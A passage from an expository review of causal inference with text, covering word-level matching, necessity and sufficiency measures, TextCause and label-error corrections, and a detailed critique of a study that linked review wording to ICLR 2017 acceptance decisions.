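|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole text | Yes | Almost never | No, if the new text describes another course |
| Insert one word | Only for a specified edit | Sometimes, if similar texts occur with and without the word | Yes, if the sentence still makes sense |
| Make the style less formal | Only if someone defines formality and what must stay the same | Sometimes, with a good measure of formality | Yes |

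The whole text is the easiest treatment to define, because every description t has a potential outcome Y(t). But as Wibisono and Wang point out, almost no description appears word for word in more than one course, so there is no comparable group from which to estimate Y(t). No one would want every course to have the same description, either. The 2018 proof for whole texts uses a measure of how much enrolment varies across all descriptions instead of comparing particular ones, so an instructor can't use the result to decide what to write.

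Treating a single word as the cause may violate consistency, because the word can be added in different ways. "Explore" could open a sentence addressed to students or replace "study" in the middle of one, and the two edits might have different effects. A style can change in even more ways. To sound informal, the instructor could ask a question, use contractions or drop the list of topics, so "the effect of informality" has to be an average over the ways people actually write informally.

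### One word at a time

Paul (2017), in *Feature Selection as Causal Inference*, treated every word in a vocabulary as a treatment in turn, in order to choose better words for classifying reviews as positive or negative. If fast-food restaurants get poor ratings, "drive-thru" will predict a bad review even though the word is neutral. Nobody has to record the type of restaurant, because the other words in the review usually reveal it. For each word, the method has three steps:

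1. A logistic regression estimates the probability that a document contains the word, given all its other words.
2. A program pairs each document that contains the word with one that doesn't but has a similar probability.
3. A statistical test compares the labels of the paired documents.

In reviews of doctors, an ordinary chi-squared test ranked "said" as the fifth most important word, because patients tend to use it when they complain about receptionists and records. Matching ranked it tenth. In film reviews, the chi-squared test put "and" among the top five words, while the top five from matching were all words of praise. Using the words chosen by matching also raised classifiers' average F1 score, across vocabularies of different sizes, by 0.021 on the kind of review they were trained on and by 0.053 on other kinds.

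One of the pairs for "said" shows how rough the matching can be. In the review with the word, a patient complains of waiting more than two hours, while in the matched review a patient praises a receptionist and reports a ten-minute wait. Both reviews are about appointments, but the patients' different experiences are enough to explain why one is negative and the other positive.

The test also has a problem. Paul gives the formula as

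χ² = (TN − CP)² / (TN + CP)

where TN is the number of documents with the word and a negative label, and CP is the number without the word and with a positive label. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and 80% of the documents are positive both with and without the word. The word makes no difference, but the formula gives (20 − 80)² / 100 = 36, which is highly significant. If 80% are positive with the word and 20% without it, the formula gives zero. McNemar's test, which the formula is supposed to represent, compares the number of pairs in which only the document with the word is positive with the number in which only the other document is.

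The printed formula also favours positive words. If half the documents without the word are positive, a word whose documents are 90% positive scores 26.7 per 100 pairs, while one whose documents are 90% negative scores 11.4. Paul reports that the top words for films were mostly positive, as we would expect if the program used the formula as printed.

A more basic difficulty is that the label is the reviewer's own rating. A bad appointment causes a patient both to write "horrible" and to rate the doctor lower, so the word doesn't cause the rating. Paul suggests imagining a reader who sees a list of a review's words and judges its sentiment differently when someone adds "terrible". The effect is then on the reader's judgement, and Paul concedes that causality applies less naturally to document classification than to other tasks. Enrolment, sales and clicks don't have this problem, since they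 come after the text.

*Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification* (Shan, Foulds and Pan, 2020) generalised the method. It matches documents on a short summary, such as a mixture of topics, because matching on estimated probabilities works poorly with thousands of variables. A simulation with 3,001 features measured how often each method ranked a feature with a real effect above an irrelevant one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Paul's approach was right 55% of the time, matching on a 50-number summary 68%, matching on a ten-number summary 54%, and comparing perfect twins 78%. The simulated data had exactly 50 hidden dimensions, and nobody knows the corresponding number for real text.

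They also applied the method to 54 State of the Union addresses, with the change in the president's approval rating as the outcome, which does come after the text. The top positive words included "faith" and "god", and the negative ones included "hitler" and "defeat". These lists are weak evidence because there were nearly 3,000 words and only 54 speeches. A speech that mentions Hitler probably dates from around the Second World War, and there may be no comparable speech without the name.

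*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) makes more modest use of such estimates, as inputs to a second classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate genuine words from spurious ones. A few examples are enough, and the classifier can be applied to new subjects, but someone first has to decide which words in the examples are genuine.

### Necessary and sufficient words

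The effect of a word also depends on the words around it. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, estimated the effects of positive words on the labels of Kindle book reviews. The average effect was 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative. For example, "This movie is excellent and marvelous" is still positive without "excellent".

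They therefore propose ranking words by two other quantities. For a word that favours a positive label, these are

- the *probability of necessity*: among texts with the word and a positive label, the share that would have been negative without it
- the *probability of sufficiency*: among texts without the word and with a negative label, the share that would have been positive with it.

Both depend on two potential outcomes of the same text, so even a randomised experiment can't measure them without a further assumption. Cheng and colleagues assume *monotonicity*, meaning that a given word either never makes a label more negative or never makes it more positive. Let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities of a positive label with and without the word, among texts that are otherwise alike. If there is also no hidden confounding, their formulas simplify to

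necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

In subject A at the invented conference, the word "rigorous" raises acceptance from 50% to 65%. If the word never causes a rejection, 0.15 / 0.65 = 23% of the accepted papers with the word would have been rejected without it (the probability of necessity), and 0.15 / 0.50 = 30% of the rejected papers without the word would have been accepted with it (the probability of sufficiency). If the word can also cause rejections, the same acceptance rates are compatible with any probability of necessity from 23% to 77%.

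The numerator in both formulas is the ordinary effect, so these quantities are less of an alternative to it than they first appear. Say "marvelous" already gives a sentence a 95% chance of a positive label, and replacing it with "excellent" raises that to 97%. The effect is 2 points and the probability of necessity is about 2%, so only the probability of sufficiency, at 40%, avoids the shrinkage.

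Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity fails for phrases such as "not excellent", and that the data then give only a range of possible values. Their classifiers usually transferred to new subjects better than classifiers based on average effects. In the most favourable comparison, accuracy on food reviews was 89.9%, against 86.3% for the best alternative. To check whether the selected words were causal, they used labels that a language model produced and people verified. This check tests whether the method agrees with people about which words express sentiment, which is easier to establish than what would happen if a writer added those words.

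### The writer's politeness and the reader's

Researchers studying a property such as politeness have to decide whose view of it counts. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) start with the writer's. The treatment T is whether the writer intends to be polite, and the effect is the difference in outcome between telling people to write politely and telling them not to, which an experimenter could actually do. But writers who intend to be polite may also intend to be brief or detailed, and nobody records those intentions.

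The reader produces the outcome, however, and sees only the text. Let T′ be whether the reader perceives the text as polite, and Z′ everything else the reader perceives that matters for the outcome. Pryzant and colleagues prove that the effect of the writer's intention equals

E[ E[Y | T′ = 1, Z′] − E[Y | T′ = 0, Z′] ]

if three assumptions hold:

1. The text accounts for every common cause of the perceived politeness and the outcome.
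2. Readers perceive politeness exactly when writers intend it.
3. Overlap holds, so texts with the same Z′ can be either polite or impolite.

The first assumption would fail if wealthier customers wrote more politely and the bank also answered them sooner, unless their complaints revealed their wealth. Sarcasm violates the second assumption. The proof also assumes that politeness and the writer's other intentions are correlated but that neither causes the other. If telling people to be polite makes them write longer complaints, the total effect of the instruction includes the effect of the extra length. The formula leaves that part out because it holds length fixed.

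### When the politeness label is wrong

Researchers rarely know what readers perceived, so they use a word list or a classifier to label each text. Pryzant and colleagues show how mistakes in these labels change the estimate. Among texts with the same Z′, let e₁ be the share of texts labelled polite that are really impolite, and e₀ the share labelled impolite that are really polite. An analyst who adjusts for Z′ will then estimate

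(true effect) × (1 − e₁ − e₀)

for those texts, and the final estimate is the average over all texts. If the true effect is always 10 points, e₁ is 10% and e₀ is 20%, the estimate is 7 points. It is too small but has the right sign.

That reassurance holds only if the effect has the same sign for all texts. Suppose politeness helps half the complaints by 10 points and harms the other half by 6, for a true average of +2. If the label's two error rates add up to 60% in the first half and are zero in the second, the estimate is (10 × 0.4 − 6) / 2 = −1. If the analysis doesn't adjust for Z′, even a very accurate label can give a misleading estimate, because its errors may be correlated with the outcome.

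If the error rates are known, an analyst can try to reverse the damage. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, studied this for treatments outside the text, such as whether a patient smokes, which a classifier infers from hospital notes. The correction, called *matrix adjustment*, works separately within each group of patients with the same confounders and outcome:

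true share = (labelled share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

If a classifier labels 30% of a group as smokers, wrongly labels 10% of the non-smokers and misses 20% of the smokers, the true share is 0.20 / 0.70 = 29%. (The paper defines its error rates the other way round, as the share of each label that is wrong, and the formula doesn't hold for those rates.)

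The division makes this correction unstable. If the two error rates add up to 90%, it multiplies any mistake in the numerator by ten. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data and Yelp reviews, and the corrected estimates fluctuated enormously. On the simulated data, using the classifier's labels uncorrected worked better, probably because the classifier was almost perfect. They suggest using the correction to find a range of plausible effects instead of a single figure.

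### TextCause

Pryzant and colleagues avoid matrix adjustment by trying to make the labels more accurate. Their algorithm, TextCause, has two stages. Most texts that contain a word from a list of polite words are polite, but many polite texts contain none of those words. The first stage therefore trains a classifier to predict the list's labels from all the words in a text. Texts that the list labelled polite keep that label, and the classifier relabels any other text as polite if it gives that text a probability of being polite above one half.

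In the second stage, a small version of BERT encodes each text and learns to predict two outcomes for it, one as if the text were polite and one as if it were not. The estimated effect is the average difference between the two predictions.

They tested TextCause on 17,000 Amazon reviews of music, where the treatment was a positive review and they simulated the clicks. They then applied it to real complaints about financial products, where the outcome was a response within 15 days. All figures in the table are percentage points:

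| | Reviews: average distance from the true effect | Complaints: estimated effect of politeness |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Measured confounders only | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Measured confounders and relabelling | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Measured confounders and text | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| TextCause | 0.4 | 10.3 |

The true effects in the reviews were between 8 and 19 points, so an average error of 0.4 points is impressive. Part of this accuracy may be luck. In one pair of settings, stronger confounding raised the true effect by 0.1 points and TextCause's estimate by 0.9, which suggests that TextCause did not remove all of the confounding. The remaining confounding raised the estimate and partly offset the remaining labelling errors, which lowered it.

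In a deliberately difficult test, the true effect was −15 points. Adjusting only for the measured confounder gave an estimate of +6.3, and TextCause gave +0.5. Pryzant and colleagues regard this as a success because their theory predicts an estimate between zero and the true effect. The TextCause estimate is closer to the true effect, but an analyst who saw it would conclude that a very harmful property had almost no effect. All the methods also became unreliable when the labels were less than 80% accurate.

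Relabelling alone more than doubles the estimate for the complaints. Relabelling changes which complaints count as polite, and the classifier may have picked up words that merely accompany politeness. Gui and Veitch later estimated an effect of 20 points from complaints to the same bureau. The evidence that politeness helps is therefore suggestive, but the size of the estimated effect depends heavily on how the analyst measures politeness and adjusts for the text.

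### Finding the feature in the data

So far the researcher has chosen the word or property in advance, but people who read a word list usually want the data to suggest one. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) calls any rule that turns a text into a few measurements a *codebook function*, g. For political candidates' biographies, g might record whether each one mentions military service. Researchers commonly develop g by reading the texts or fitting a topic model, then use the same texts to estimate effects. Using the same texts for both steps causes two problems.

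The first problem is that the quantity being estimated isn't fixed. Suppose four people answer an open question after an experiment. With the treatment, the first two would talk about morals and the last two about polarisation. Without it, the first two would talk about taxes and the last two about immigration. If the first two people get the treatment, the researcher sees answers about only morals and immigration and creates two categories. If the first and third get it, all four topics appear and the researcher may create four. The categories used to measure one person's answer depend on who else got the treatment, which breaks a basic assumption of the analysis.

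The second problem is overfitting. If 1,000 features have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the largest estimate will typically be about 6.5 points. A researcher who reports that feature will have an impressive result and a plausible explanation for it, because people are good at explaining patterns after seeing them.

Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the texts at random, by default in half. The researcher can search the first half freely, but has to choose g, name its categories and check them before looking at the second half. The researcher then uses the second half once, to estimate the effect. If the researcher revises g after seeing the second half, both problems return.

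Splitting the texts doesn't remove confounding. In a catalogue, popular lecturers will write livelier descriptions in both halves, so liveliness will look just as effective in the second half as in the first.

Assigning texts at random doesn't randomize the features inside them. For these *latent treatments*, Egami and colleagues rely on two assumptions from earlier work by Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer. *Sufficiency* requires that any two texts with the same measured features would get the same average response. A biography that mentions military service and one that adds a dishonourable discharge have the same value of g, but readers would probably respond to them differently. *Common support* requires that every combination of features can occur. Topic proportions are awkward treatments for a related reason, because they add up to one and so one topic can't increase while all the others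 stay constant.

### The maximally influential feature

Wibisono and Wang search for the feature of a text that has the largest causal effect. They represent a candidate feature by a function f that gives each description a score strictly between 0 and 1. For formality, the score could be the share of raters who would call the description formal. The "feature-on" average outcome gives more weight to descriptions with higher scores, and the "feature-off" average gives more weight to those with lower scores. The comparison is only between courses that have the same confounders and whose descriptions are alike in every other respect. The *maximally influential feature* is the f with the largest difference between the two averages.

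Suppose that among comparable courses, half the descriptions score 0.8 and attract 50 students, and half score 0.2 and attract 40. The feature-on average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48, and the feature-off average is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 42. The effect of the feature is 6 students, although replacing a low-scoring description with a high-scoring one would add 10. The effect is smaller because it compares a mix with 80% high-scoring descriptions to a mix with 20%, so an instructor shouldn't read it as the gain from a particular rewrite.

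To compare narrow features with broad ones, the search maximises a weighted version of the difference,

E[ f × (Y − m) ]

where m is the average enrolment of courses with the same confounders and content. In the example, m is 45 and the result is 1.5. Without the weighting, the search could favour a rare pattern that happens to occur in a few successful descriptions. A researcher can also fix the average score in advance, so that the search looks for a feature of a given breadth.

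Reading the result as an effect requires consistency, no unobserved confounding for the whole text, and overlap among descriptions that are alike apart from the feature. To adjust for content alone, Wibisono and Wang also assume that, among courses with the same confounders and content, a feature such as formality is unrelated to every other aspect of the writing, including length and directness. Real descriptions probably do not satisfy this assumption, since formal writing tends to be less direct. The estimate would then describe a group of properties that change together.

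If only upper and lower limits restrict f, the search selects the f that gives the highest score to every description with more students than expected and the lowest to every description with fewer. This "feature" is the success that the confounders and content don't explain, so people have to read the descriptions to work out what the successful ones share. If the data lack a confounder, the search will tend to find traces of it, because it selects whatever has the largest association. Wibisono and Wang recommend the method mainly for exploration and evaluate the chosen feature on separate data.

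The text experiments used simulated outcomes that depended on one known property, which was formality, toxicity or sentiment. In online comments where formality determined the outcome, the learned feature achieved a weighted difference of 1.4, compared with 2.0 for a perfect measure of formality and 0.24 for the best split by topic. The method also worked when formality raised scores in threads asking for advice but lowered them in casual ones. Formal comments averaged 0.85 and informal ones 0.28 in the advice threads, compared with 0.22 and 0.81 in the casual threads.

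These results show that the method can recover a single strong property. In a real catalogue, many weaker properties would be mixed together, and the instructor could change only some of them. Wibisono and Wang therefore try to split each text's encoding into content, which must stay the same, and style, which may change. This worked on simple reviews of food and drink, where two existing style encodings could still be used to predict whether a review was about food or drink with at least 96% accuracy. It didn't work well on 20,000 real news headlines, where the "style" the network learned was mostly the sentence's grammatical structure. A search for the most influential style would therefore have missed most of the choices a headline writer makes.

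## The peer review study at ICLR 2017

Fytas and colleagues applied deep residualization to reviews from the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, to find which words in a review lead to acceptance. The data did not record the papers' subjects, so they controlled for the text of each abstract instead. Earlier versions of the method could only control for categories, such as a brand or a course level.

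### The data and the classifiers

The reviews come from the ICLR 2017 section of PeerRead, a public collection. It was the only section with reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, and it contains 427 papers, 172 of them accepted, and about 1,300 reviews. Fytas and colleagues found that PeerRead included the meta-reviews, in which the chairs announce their decisions, among the ordinary reviews. They separated the two because text that announces the decision makes prediction too easy.

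They then trained three kinds of classifier. One predicts the conference's decision from all of a paper's reviews, another predicts it from the meta-review, and the third predicts from a single review whether the reviewer scored the paper above 5 out of 10. Some versions used SciBERT, a variant of BERT trained on 1.7 million scientific papers. Others passed SciBERT's word representations to a recurrent network with attention.

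| Text | What the classifier predicts | SciBERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews of a paper | Conference's decision | 86.8% | – |
| Meta-review | Conference's decision | 89.5% | 86.8% |
| One review | That reviewer's recommendation | 80.3% | 70.5% |

The test set had only 38 papers, so 89.5% means 34 correct predictions and 86.8% means 33. Predicting rejection for every paper would have given 23 correct predictions. The improvement of 15.8 points over the best earlier system amounts to six more correct predictions. Fytas and colleagues report no margins of error, but a 95% interval for 33 out of 38 runs from about 73% to 94%.

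Later results suggest that the true figure may be near the bottom of that range. In *Decoupling Scores and Text*, Wen (2026) collected about 30,000 submissions to ICLR from 2021 to 2025, trained classifiers on the earlier years and tested them on 2025. SciBERT, trained on the part of each review that lists weaknesses, was right 71% of the time, compared with about 68% for always predicting rejection. The best language model reached 81% from text, while a simple rule that accepts papers with an average score above 5.8 reached 91%. Wen's data cover different years and count papers withdrawn after review as rejected, but review text is still a much weaker guide to decisions than the 2017 figures suggest.

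### The first word lists

Fytas and colleagues explained the SciBERT classifier with LIME and the recurrent network with attention. They averaged each word's scores over the test set and kept the 50 highest-scoring words. For individual reviews, the recurrent network's list included "comprehensive", "carefully" and "novelty", but also "gan", "lda" (probably a topic model), "twitter" and "nintendo". SciBERT's list began with "interspeech", a speech conference, and "zhang".

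Some entries look like artifacts of averaging. Mor and colleagues warned that a word that occurs only once can top an averaged list because it mattered in that one text. SciBERT's list contains "prons", "p6" and "04562", which are very unlikely to occur in many reviews, and the reported accuracies imply a test set of only 132 reviews.

Fytas and colleagues worried instead that many of these words are not causes. They suggest that top researchers work on new topics such as GANs and are also more likely to get their papers accepted. This is a good example of confounding, but the confounder is the researcher, and the study controls only for the subject.

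They also discuss "efficiency", which might help a paper on real-time translation and be irrelevant to one on GANs. In this example the word's effect differs between subjects, and adjustment averages such differences without removing them. Their example of "novelty" is closer to the problem the method addresses, because theoretical subjects may call for more novelty and also have higher acceptance rates.

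### Controlling for the abstract

In the residualized versions, SciBERT turns the abstract into 768 numbers, and a small network uses them to make a preliminary prediction. The model then uses the review to improve on that prediction. Fytas and colleagues built three variants, which differ in how they encode the review and score its words. The first uses the recurrent network and attention, the second counts of words and short phrases, and the third SciBERT and LIME.

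They judged each list of 50 words or phrases by its informativeness coefficient, I(L), measured here as the fall in cross-entropy when the words join the abstract in a logistic regression. The last three columns give F1 scores for regressions on the words, the abstract, or both:

| | I(L) | Words | Abstract | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual reviews** | | | | |
| Plain regression | 0.0058 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
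| Regression with abstract as input | 0.0163 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Attention | 0.0252 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Attention, residualized | 0.0907 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.0115 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LIME, residualized | 0.0301 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Word counts | 0.0039 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Word counts, residualized | 0.0128 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| **Meta-reviews** | | | | |
| Plain regression | 0.1547 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
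| Regression with abstract as input | 0.1906 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Attention | 0.1862 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Attention, residualized | 0.2113 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Residualizing raised I(L) in every comparison. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an I(L) of 0.0907 means that adding the words multiplies the predicted probability of the reviewer's actual recommendation by 1.09 on average, compared with 1.03 for the original attention list.

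As expected, the residualized attention list also has a slightly lower F1 score than the original list when used alone (0.59 against 0.60) but a higher one when combined with the abstract (0.64 against 0.60). Fytas and colleagues explain that the original list included words that repeated information in the abstract, and that residualizing replaced them with words that add new information.

Residualization removed "gan", "lda" and "variational" from the attention list and brought in "premise", "consistently", "elegantly" and "sufficiently". But "adagrad", a method for training networks, moved up from 17th place to 10th, and "cdl", probably a type of recommender system, appears in both residualized neural lists after being in neither of the original ones. The residualized word-count list still contains "gans", although it fell from 15th place to 45th. Some technical words may belong in these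 lists, for instance if reviewers often asked for a comparison with Adagrad, but "cdl" is hard to defend as a general reason for accepting or rejecting papers.

### How far to trust the improvement

Fytas and colleagues report one split of the data and no repeated runs, whereas Pryzant and colleagues used 500 random splits. If the regressions were tested on the same 132 reviews, the rise in F1 from 0.60 to 0.64 corresponds to roughly five reviews and the fall from 0.60 to 0.59 to about one. When two classifiers disagree on 30 reviews, one will often get at least five more right than the other by chance. Reviews of the same paper also tend to agree, so 132 reviews of 38 papers contain less information than 132 unrelated reviews would.

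The abstract barely predicts the outcome. Its F1 is 0.55 for individual reviews and 0.50 for meta-reviews, while guessing would give about 0.50 because recommendations in the test set were almost evenly split. Perhaps a paper's subject had little influence on its chances at ICLR 2017. Then there was little confounding by subject to remove, and something else, such as luck in training, would have to explain why I(L) more than tripled. Or perhaps the subject did matter and the regression failed to extract it from the embedding, in which case much of the confounding remains.

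A placebo test could help to separate these explanations by pairing each paper with another paper's abstract, retraining the residualized network, and repeating this many times. If I(L) rose just as much with the wrong abstracts, controlling for the subject could not explain the rise.

### The four assumptions

Fytas and colleagues make their causal reading conditional on four assumptions and defend each one.

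1. **The subject is the only confounder.** They concede that reviewers may favour famous authors, especially since reviewers at ICLR 2017 could see the authors' names, but they say that nobody can adjust for every source of bias. They also consider writing quality and argue that it is not an external confounder, because a reviewer will mention poor writing in the review.
2. **The abstract can stand in for the subject.** An abstract should reflect a paper's main topic, so they treat it as a noisy version of the subject.
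3. **The embedding captures the subject.** They point to SciBERT's strong results on other scientific texts.
4. **Effects are additive**, so that Y(t) = f_c(t) + ε. They describe this as a standard assumption in observational studies.

*Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* (Manzoor and Shah, 2020) provides direct evidence from the same conference against the first assumption. It compares ICLR 2017 with ICLR 2018, when the conference began to hide authors' names. In 2017, papers with at least one author at an institution in the United States or Canada scored 0.665 points higher on average than other papers. In 2018 the gap was 0.297 points. Manzoor and Shah attribute the difference of 0.369 points (95% interval 0.047 to 0.690) to reviewers seeing the affiliations.

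The wording of the reviews changed too. Manzoor and Shah trained one classifier to identify a paper's group from its reviews and another to identify it from the abstract, as a control for topic. Once the names were hidden, the group became significantly harder to identify from the reviews, relative to the abstracts. Neither the ratings nor the wording changed significantly between later pairs of years, when the names were hidden in both years.

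This comparison assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same from 2017 to 2018. If so, visible affiliation was a common cause of the reviews and the scores in the data that Fytas and colleagues used. Its effect of about 0.37 points is too small to explain a word's association with a one-point difference in score, but it could explain weaker associations.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a related question, whether posting a preprint before review helps a paper get into ICLR. They treated the paper's authors and quality as confounders, as well as its topic. Because quality is hard to measure, they used citation counts to correct for it.

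The defence concerning writing quality is backwards. If bad writing leads a reviewer both to write "confusing" and to give a low score, then writing quality is a confounder. Traces of it in the review would help if the review were the text used for adjustment, but here the review is the treatment, so those traces are the problem.

The second and third assumptions are easier to check than Fytas and colleagues suggest. A few people could label 427 papers by subject within days, then test how well the embedding predicts the labels. SciBERT's reputation can't replace this test, because when Veitch and colleagues adjusted for an ordinary BERT embedding of real abstracts, their estimates were further from the truth than with no adjustment. Fytas and colleagues did not adapt SciBERT to their task because they feared overfitting on so few reviews.

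The additivity assumption fails for most yes-or-no outcomes. Reviewers gave scores from 1 to 10, and Fytas and colleagues turned these into a yes-or-no outcome by splitting them at 5. Additivity would at least have been possible with the original scores. They could also have measured I(L) in squared error, as the proof requires, instead of cross-entropy. Even then, the proof would apply to whole reviews and not to a list of 50 words.

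### The reviewer's opinion

Suppose a reviewer decides that a paper is not good enough, gives it a 4, and then writes that the experiments are unconvincing. The word "unconvincing" will predict low scores in any subject, however well the analyst controls for the abstract. But deleting the word would not change the 4, because the reviewer's opinion caused both the word and the score.

Fytas and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. It seems more damaging than favouritism towards famous authors because it applies to nearly every evaluative word on their lists. Research on reviewing makes it plausible. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes an account of peer review in which reviewers have an attitude before reading, form an impression while reading, and reason out a written judgement afterwards. It also quotes a finding that people who mark students'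 work often judge it as a whole and later use the official criteria to justify the grade.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer whether writers of product reviews weighed the points before choosing a rating, or started with a feeling and wrote the text to justify it. They infer the first if the star rating is close to the average sentiment of all the sentences, and the second if it is closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. By this test, the feeling came first in 44% of Yelp reviews, 46% of Amazon reviews and 61% of app reviews. These percentages are only suggestive, because a person who starts with a balanced opinion may also write a balanced review, and nobody asked the writers which came first.

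Writing a review can change the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who starts listing a paper's weaknesses may find more than expected and lower the score. But the reviewer lowers it because of finding those flaws, and would presumably lower it just as much if the review described them in other words.

The objection is weaker when one person writes the text and another makes the decision. A chair who reads "unconvincing" in a review may well reject the paper because of it. Fytas and colleagues did not residualize their classifier for this case, which predicts the conference's decision from the reviews. They residualized only the classifiers for individual reviews and meta-reviews, where the author of the text also gives the score or announces the decision.

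The reviewers' scores can be used to roughly control for their opinions when studying chairs' decisions. Fytas and colleagues report that the average score alone predicts the 2017 decisions with 95% accuracy, and conclude that the committee mostly followed the reviewers. In Wen's data, scores alone reached 91%, while no combination of scores and text exceeded 87%. More information cannot make the best possible prediction worse, so the drop must come from the models. Still, these results give no sign that wording influences chairs beyond the scores.

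### Experiments that changed the reviews

Two randomized experiments come closer to testing whether wording matters. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive automatic feedback. A system of language models pointed out vague, mistaken or unprofessional comments, and reviewers could revise their text or ignore the feedback. About 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases.

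The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly either, at 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none. A rough 95% interval for the effect on acceptance, calculated from the number of papers, runs from −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points. This rules out a large effect of being selected, but most selected reviews did not change, so the effect of an actual revision could be several times larger.

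*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. Some papers and reviewers were randomly assigned either to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when language models were allowed, and a detector classed 37% of them as written by humans, compared with 52% under the ban. Average scores were nearly the same under the two policies (3.31 and 3.32), as were acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%).

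In both experiments, the prose changed, reviewers had little new reason to change their opinions, and the outcomes hardly changed. We would expect this if most of the wording reflects the reviewer's judgement. But neither experiment added or removed words such as "unconvincing". Testing whether those words sway chairs would require randomly assigning chairs different versions of the same review, with the scores held fixed.

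### From words to the merits of papers

Fytas and colleagues draw a conclusion about papers rather than words. They take "novelty" as a sign that originality leads reviewers to recommend acceptance, "carefully" and "convince" as signs of soundness, and "elegantly" and "readable" as signs of clarity. The objection about the reviewer's opinion only partly applies to this reading, because a paper's originality exists before anyone forms an opinion of it. But the treatment is now a property of the paper, and the review measures it only through the judgment of someone who is also deciding on a score.

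The word lists are weak evidence for such a conclusion. In the top 50 or 100 words, Fytas and colleagues find support for originality, soundness, clarity and substance, and possible support for meaningful comparison, impact and appropriateness. If every criterion can be matched to some word on a list, the list cannot show which criteria matter most. Attention scores also have no sign, so "novelty" could be on the list because reviewers praised a paper's novelty or because they complained that it had none.

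Other evidence ranks the criteria differently. Reviewers for the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics scored each criterion separately. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports that their overall recommendations correlated at 0.59 with substance, 0.42 with clarity, 0.08 with originality and 0.01 with soundness. These are correlations from a different conference, but they are a reason for caution about the claim that originality and soundness drive recommendations.

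Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, studied 16,853 reviews from ICLR 2017 to 2020. They classified sentences about novelty, motivation, experiments, related work and presentation as positive, negative or neutral. Most reviews with scores above 6 had nothing negative about novelty, motivation or presentation, though many criticised the experiments or the related work. Praise for presentation was spread fairly evenly over high and low scores, so they infer that presentation plays little part in the decision. By contrast, Fytas and colleagues had concluded that clarity was one of the main factors. In both studies, the criteria come from text written by the same reviewer who chose the score, so a general liking for the paper could affect everything the reviewer wrote about it.

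Li, Culotta and Mattei (2026) deal with this more carefully in their study of school reviews, *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*. They state that they treat mentions of a topic as proxies for real conditions at a school. For example, they use the reviews that mention bullying only to decide whether a school has the treatment, and they adjust for the text of its other reviews. This adjustment reduced the estimated effect of bullying on a school's average rating from −0.26 to −0.16 standard units, and that of good academic performance from +0.87 to +0.66.

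The same design would suit peer review, where most papers have three or more reviewers. An analyst could measure "novelty" in one review and adjust for what the other reviewers wrote. That would control for merits and faults that every reviewer noticed, but not for one reviewer's own enthusiasm. The school study has a similar problem because its average ratings include those from parents who complained about bullying, and an angry parent may both mention bullying and give a low rating.

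### Decorrelated explanations

Fytas and colleagues also argue that their lists are useful even if the four assumptions fail, because the method still separates the explanation of a classifier from the text that the researcher wants to control for. In an earlier version of the paper, they call this "decorrelating" the explanations. An organiser who wants to know how reviewers describe papers they like, whatever the subject, would find "sufficiently" more useful than "gan", and would not need to believe that either word changes a decision.

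The higher I(L) and the loss of "gan" and "lda" suggest that the lists depend less on the abstract, but this evidence is indirect because I(L) also rises when a list becomes more predictive. Unlike Pryzant and colleagues, Fytas and colleagues did not separately measure the association between their words and the confounders. They could have tested this by predicting a paper's subject from the 50 words, before and after residualizing, and checking whether the accuracy fell. A hidden common cause could not invalidate that result, because the claim concerns only the words and the measured subject.

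## Testing the methods where the true effect is known

A deconfounding experiment shows how a model's explanations change when someone controls for the measured confounders. It can't show whether they improved, because nobody has the correct list of words to compare them with. In the invented conference example, a method that drops both "gan" and "rigorous" is right about one word and wrong about the other, and we know which only because we made up the data. With real reviews, both deletions would look like improvements, since both words reveal the subject.

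An analyst can check predictions against outcomes held back from training, but cannot observe the effect, Y(1) − Y(0), for any text. In their 2020 review, Keith and colleagues call the evaluation of causal estimates an open research area and say that text makes it harder.

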